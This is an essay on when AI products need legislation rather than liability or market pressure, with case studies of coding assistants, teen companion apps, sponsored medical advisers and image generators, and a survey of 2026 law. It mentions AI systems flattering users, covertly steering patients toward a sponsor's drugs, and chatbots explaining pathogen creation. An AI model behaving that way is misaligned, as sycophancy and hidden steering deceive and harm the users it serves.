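In Shavell's basic model, liability alone is best if victims always sue and companies can pay in full. Regulation alone is best if suits are very unlikely or companies have very little to lose. In between, the best policy is usually a modest regulatory standard for everyone, with liability giving the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. This account of when regulation is unnecessary assumes that companies know how dangerous their products are. A developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it can pay in full.

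### The uneasy case for product liability

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that even liability is often not worth its cost when the victims are a company's own customers, because customers punish dangerous products without help from a court. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an E. coli outbreak. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study blamed the drivers. Customers may therefore also punish a company for a fault its product doesn't have.

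Many of these products also have to meet safety regulations, and insurance often compensates the injured, so liability should get credit only for the safety and compensation it adds. Polinsky and Shavell report that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable improvement in safety from liability, while its legal expenses exceed what victims receive. They conclude that the case for liability is weak for goods such as cars and drugs, but stronger for products that sell in small numbers, because the press and regulators watch them less closely, and for harm to strangers, who can't punish a company by no longer buying from it.

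In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that accepting this argument would mean abolishing even ordinary negligence claims against the makers of widely sold goods, and that surprisingly little evidence supports doing so. A few stories about falling sales don't show that markets generally keep products safe, and inconclusive studies don't show that liability has no effect. They doubt that any body of law could pass such a test. They also believe that people wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it to account, a consideration Polinsky and Shavell leave out because they set fairness aside. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but they would reform it rather than abolish it.

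"The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" applies only partly to AI. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gets a lot of press coverage, so an obvious fault can be corrected quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery was. But Polinsky and Shavell expect markets to respond weakly to harms that are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace, and slanted advice is often all of these. They also rely on regulators to help make products safe, and most AI products have no equivalent of the agencies that approve drugs or set standards for cars.

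Opponents of AI legislation often make the reverse argument, that liability makes regulation unnecessary. Either argument may be right about a given product. But accepting both would leave only the market as a safeguard, and neither argument supports relying on the market alone when harms are hidden.

### How AI rules can fail

Rules can also fail at their own purpose. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how a rule may do little about the harm it targets or may conflict with something else that society values.

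Guha and colleagues' example of a badly targeted rule concerns biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explained how to make them. Reports of the exercise added to calls to license AI models or restrict open ones. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might be more effective. They tested a version of ChatGPT much weaker than today's models, so their comparison is no longer a good guide to the danger. But a legislature still needs to ask how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it.

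Some rules are impossible to follow or enforce. A law might require developers to put an invisible mark in AI-written text, but researchers dispute whether any such mark is reliable. Developers also can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. New York's new law on companion chatbots forbids "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors but defines neither word, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). Researchers also have no single way to measure sycophancy.

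Rules can also contradict one another. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, complains of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

It is also hard to know when to legislate. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have legislated before it knew what it needed, or it may have given up too early under pressure. Waiting is also risky. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed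 three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Licensing could protect large companies from competition. If a licence costs $10 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue pays 0.2% of it, while one with $20 million pays half. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), which summarizes research by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few well-resourced companies. OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate for licensing in 2023. Early in 2026, OpenAI also joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots, according to the California State Assembly. A large company can sincerely support a good rule, but it also benefits from rules that its rivals can't afford to follow.

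Exempting small companies reduces that problem by sparing new competitors. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But an exemption based on size can also spare the companies that liability deters least. In the $10 billion example, the developer with too little to lose skipped the testing. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would be safer, if regulators could measure them.

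Estimates of the overall cost of AI legislation are weak. Schruers's association calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions.

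### Options short of a licence

A legislature that finds a real gap has several cheaper options than licensing, each suited to a different failure.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users can't tell how well a product serves them | People may ignore the information or be unable to use it |
| Data portability | Users lose too much by leaving | It doesn't help if every product has the same fault |
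| Audits and incident reports | The developer alone can see the fault | An auditor may depend on the company that pays it |
| Liability | Victims can identify who harmed them | The injurer may be unable to pay |
| Taxes | The harm to others has a known cost | Few AI harms have one |
| Bans on specific uses | A use is harmful whoever pays for it | A vague ban also catches harmless uses |

Disclosure is usually the cheapest option, but how well it works depends on what is disclosed. In the experiments on steering, simple labels did little, while showing users the chatbot's instructions helped somewhat. Stanford HAI favours reporting of harmful incidents and independent audits under government oversight, since both let officials learn about risks without hiring a large staff. Such measures seem a sensible first step when nobody outside the company knows how serious a problem is.

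A tax works well in a case like the sales tool that earned its user £10 by taking ten pence worth of attention from each of 200 people. A tax of ten pence a message would cost him £20, so he would stop, but someone who earned £30 from the messages would pay it and carry on. A tax would work badly for false claims in an election, because nobody knows how much harm each one does.

Licensing makes the most sense where one release could cause irreversible harm that its developer could never pay for. Few everyday products fit that description, so the four cases below need less regulation than licensing would impose.

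### A coding assistant sold to firms

The argument that competition makes legislation unnecessary is nearly sound for coding assistants. A software firm can give two assistants the same work, run its tests on the results and move to the better one when its contract ends. The firm pays the assistant's developer directly and benefits when the code works. The argument is weaker when a security flaw goes unnoticed for years and exposes the personal data of the firm's customers.

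General law covers much of that risk. The firm that sells the software may be liable to its customers under contract, negligence or data protection law, so it has a reason to check the code. It can also negotiate with the assistant's developer over who pays if the code is faulty. A new statute would add paperwork for two companies that can already protect themselves.

Legislation for this product is therefore unnecessary. California's lawmakers seem to have thought the same about the risks their companion chatbot law addresses, since the law excludes tools used solely for productivity or technical assistance, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). The case against legislation would be weaker if there were evidence that AI-written flaws were causing large losses that victims could not trace.

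The case against legislation also doesn't extend to everything the underlying model can do. A model that writes software well may also be able to hack into other people's systems. The draft bill in Congress defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon of mass destruction. Many developers couldn't pay for harm on that scale, and the victims would be strangers to them. That makes the case for regulation much stronger, even if most customers encounter the model as a harmless assistant.

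### A companion app open to teenagers

The assumption that users choose what is good for them fails here, and parents can't easily correct a teenager's choice. The market is also large. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

General law applies broadly. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers may already violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Cases under general law can also be expensive for companies. One of the largest social media companies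 agreed in August 2026 to pay states and territories up to $17.1 billion and change its platform to protect young users, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

But these cases take years, and Shavell's factors point towards regulation. A family will sue over a death, but probably not over lost sleep or a faded friendship. The developer also has conversation logs that the parents don't. A small developer may be unable to pay damages. For example, a bankrupt Character.AI attracted a bid worth only about $32 million for its whole platform.

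A narrow rule would probably have a modest cost. If audits and safety measures cost an app $2 million a year, and preventing a death is worth about $13 million, roughly the value American agencies use, the rule would cover its cost by preventing one death every six and a half years. Reducing lesser harms would add to the benefit. However, some teenagers would lose benefits, and adults would give up privacy to prove their age.

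Narrow legislation therefore seems justified for this product. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, comes fairly close to being narrow enough. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that a developer that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must have a plan for users who talk about suicide. By default, the chatbot can't send a child notifications or, in most cases, remember earlier conversations. The defaults also limit use to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, although nothing shows that two hours is a better limit than one or three. Parents can change these settings, so families who disagree with the legislature still have a choice.

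New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies more on bans. It prohibits a dozen features when a companion talks to someone under 18. Some of the bans are easy to defend, such as those on encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help. Others could prohibit harmless behaviour. The law bars outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, for example, so a companion might not be allowed to say which of two poems it liked better. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

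A law's penalties matter as much as its wording. New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, allows fines of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*. The maximum for a month is about $450,000, which is 8% of Character.AI's revenue in its best month but trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The new law is stronger because it lets the attorney general seek damages and have the chatbot shut down.

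This conclusion would change if teenagers moved to unregulated apps in response, or if courts began to apply consumer protection law quickly enough to deter developers. It would also change if good studies found that companions helped most of the teenagers who used them and that the time limits did nothing for the rest.

### A medical adviser sponsored by a drug maker

Patients can't judge the advice such a product gives, and they don't pay for it. Competition between advisers with rival sponsors might help, but it wouldn't correct a bias that all the sponsors shared.

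Here, general law already forbids much of the misconduct. In 2020 Practice Fusion, an American medical-records software company, paid $145 million to resolve investigations into kickbacks it had taken from an opioid maker in return for showing doctors alerts that encouraged them to prescribe opioids. Most countries also prohibit advertising prescription drugs to the public. The United States allows it, so the law is less clear on apps that advise American patients directly.

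The main gap is detection, because each patient sees only one plausible answer. Suppose steering earns the drug maker $30 million a year, and a court would make it pay $100 million if anyone could prove what it had done. With a 10% chance of proof, it expects to pay $10 million and goes ahead. If it had to keep records that raised the chance to 50%, it would expect to pay $50 million and stop. Because a drug maker can usually afford the damages, a rule about evidence can make existing law work without a new prohibition.

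The right statute would require the adviser to disclose its sponsor, keep its instructions and a record of its answers, and let independent auditors inspect both. Texas requires health care providers to disclose when they use AI with patients, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). That disclosure doesn't tell patients who paid for the AI's advice.

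*Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford HAI, proposes the broader remedy of imposing a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of AI agents. This could cover conflicts of interest that nobody has thought of yet, but courts would have to decide what loyalty requires. If auditors could reliably detect steering from outside, even the record-keeping rule might be unnecessary. But if sponsored advisers kept steering patients despite audits, banning the sponsorship would be the better remedy.

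### An image generator

Most uses of an image generator harm nobody, and customers can see at once whether they like the picture, so competition can push companies to serve them well without legislation. But competition doesn't protect the people in the pictures, as the sexualised images made with Grok showed.

A victim may have a claim against the person who asked for the image, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and there may be hundreds of others, so suing them all would be impractical. The developer can prevent all of the images with one safeguard, so it makes sense to hold the developer responsible. Virginia and Oregon are trying to do that under existing laws, but the courts have not yet ruled.

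Specific legislation has gaps too. The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made by AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Because the law targets publication, victims can use it only once the picture is already online. It also probably doesn't cover many of Grok's pictures, which showed women in bikinis or underwear.

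A narrow statute is also justified here. It should forbid making sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, and make developers liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Compliance should cost little if most developers already had such safeguards, as Virginia alleges. Licensing every image generator would burden thousands of harmless uses and add little protection.

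A new statute would add much less if courts held developers liable under general law. It would also achieve less if most offenders made the images at home with downloaded models, because no company could then refuse their requests.

### The law in December 2026

The law already treats these products differently, but not always in line with the test. Legislatures have been most active on chatbots that talk to children, where the case for legislation is strong. Tulfo and Liu report that lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbots and AI in health care since 2025. Many more bills concern other uses of AI. The trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law.

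The European Union's approach is broader. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting a person's age or disability to the same effect. These bans could apply to a companion app that plays on a teenager's loneliness, or to a medical adviser that hides its sponsor's influence. They probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that steers someone from one decent book to another, which seems right, because the buyer loses little. Again, someone has to prove that the technique distorted the decision, which is difficult. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers, which may help investigators find evidence that users can't see.

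In the United States, the main dispute is over who should legislate. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the plan would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but would not let them regulate AI development.

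That division resembles the one between general law and legislation, but two details of the plan fit the test badly. Under the plan, states should not penalise developers when third parties use their products unlawfully. For image generators, this would protect developers, the only party that can easily prevent the harm. States should also not "unduly burden" the use of AI for acts that would be lawful without it, but AI can make a lawful act harmful by making it easy, as with booking forty restaurant tables.

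Congress has not passed the plan. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while leaving general law and protections for minors in place. One of its two sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her party won majorities in both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without her Republican co-author.

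Schruers argues that different rules in every state burden small companies most and could lead some to withdraw from the stricter states. Fiefia answers that states can try different approaches and show Congress which ones work. Both points are reasonable, and which is stronger depends partly on the product. A chatbot's settings for children can easily vary from state to state, but a developer can't train a separate frontier model for each one.

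There is still very little evidence of what the new laws achieve. California's first companion law took effect in January 2026, but companies don't have to file annual reports until July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Chatbot Too Friendly*. The state replaced its rules for minors in September, before any of those reports existed. Character.AI ended open-ended chats with minors in November 2025, a month after California passed the first law but before it took effect. The company was also facing lawsuits at the time, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

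Differences between states could eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could compare teenagers in California, where parents can change the limits, with those in New York, which bans certain features outright, and with those in states that have no such law. The comparison will work only if companies offer different products in different states. If they find it simpler to apply the strictest rules everywhere, teenagers in every state will use much the same chatbot.
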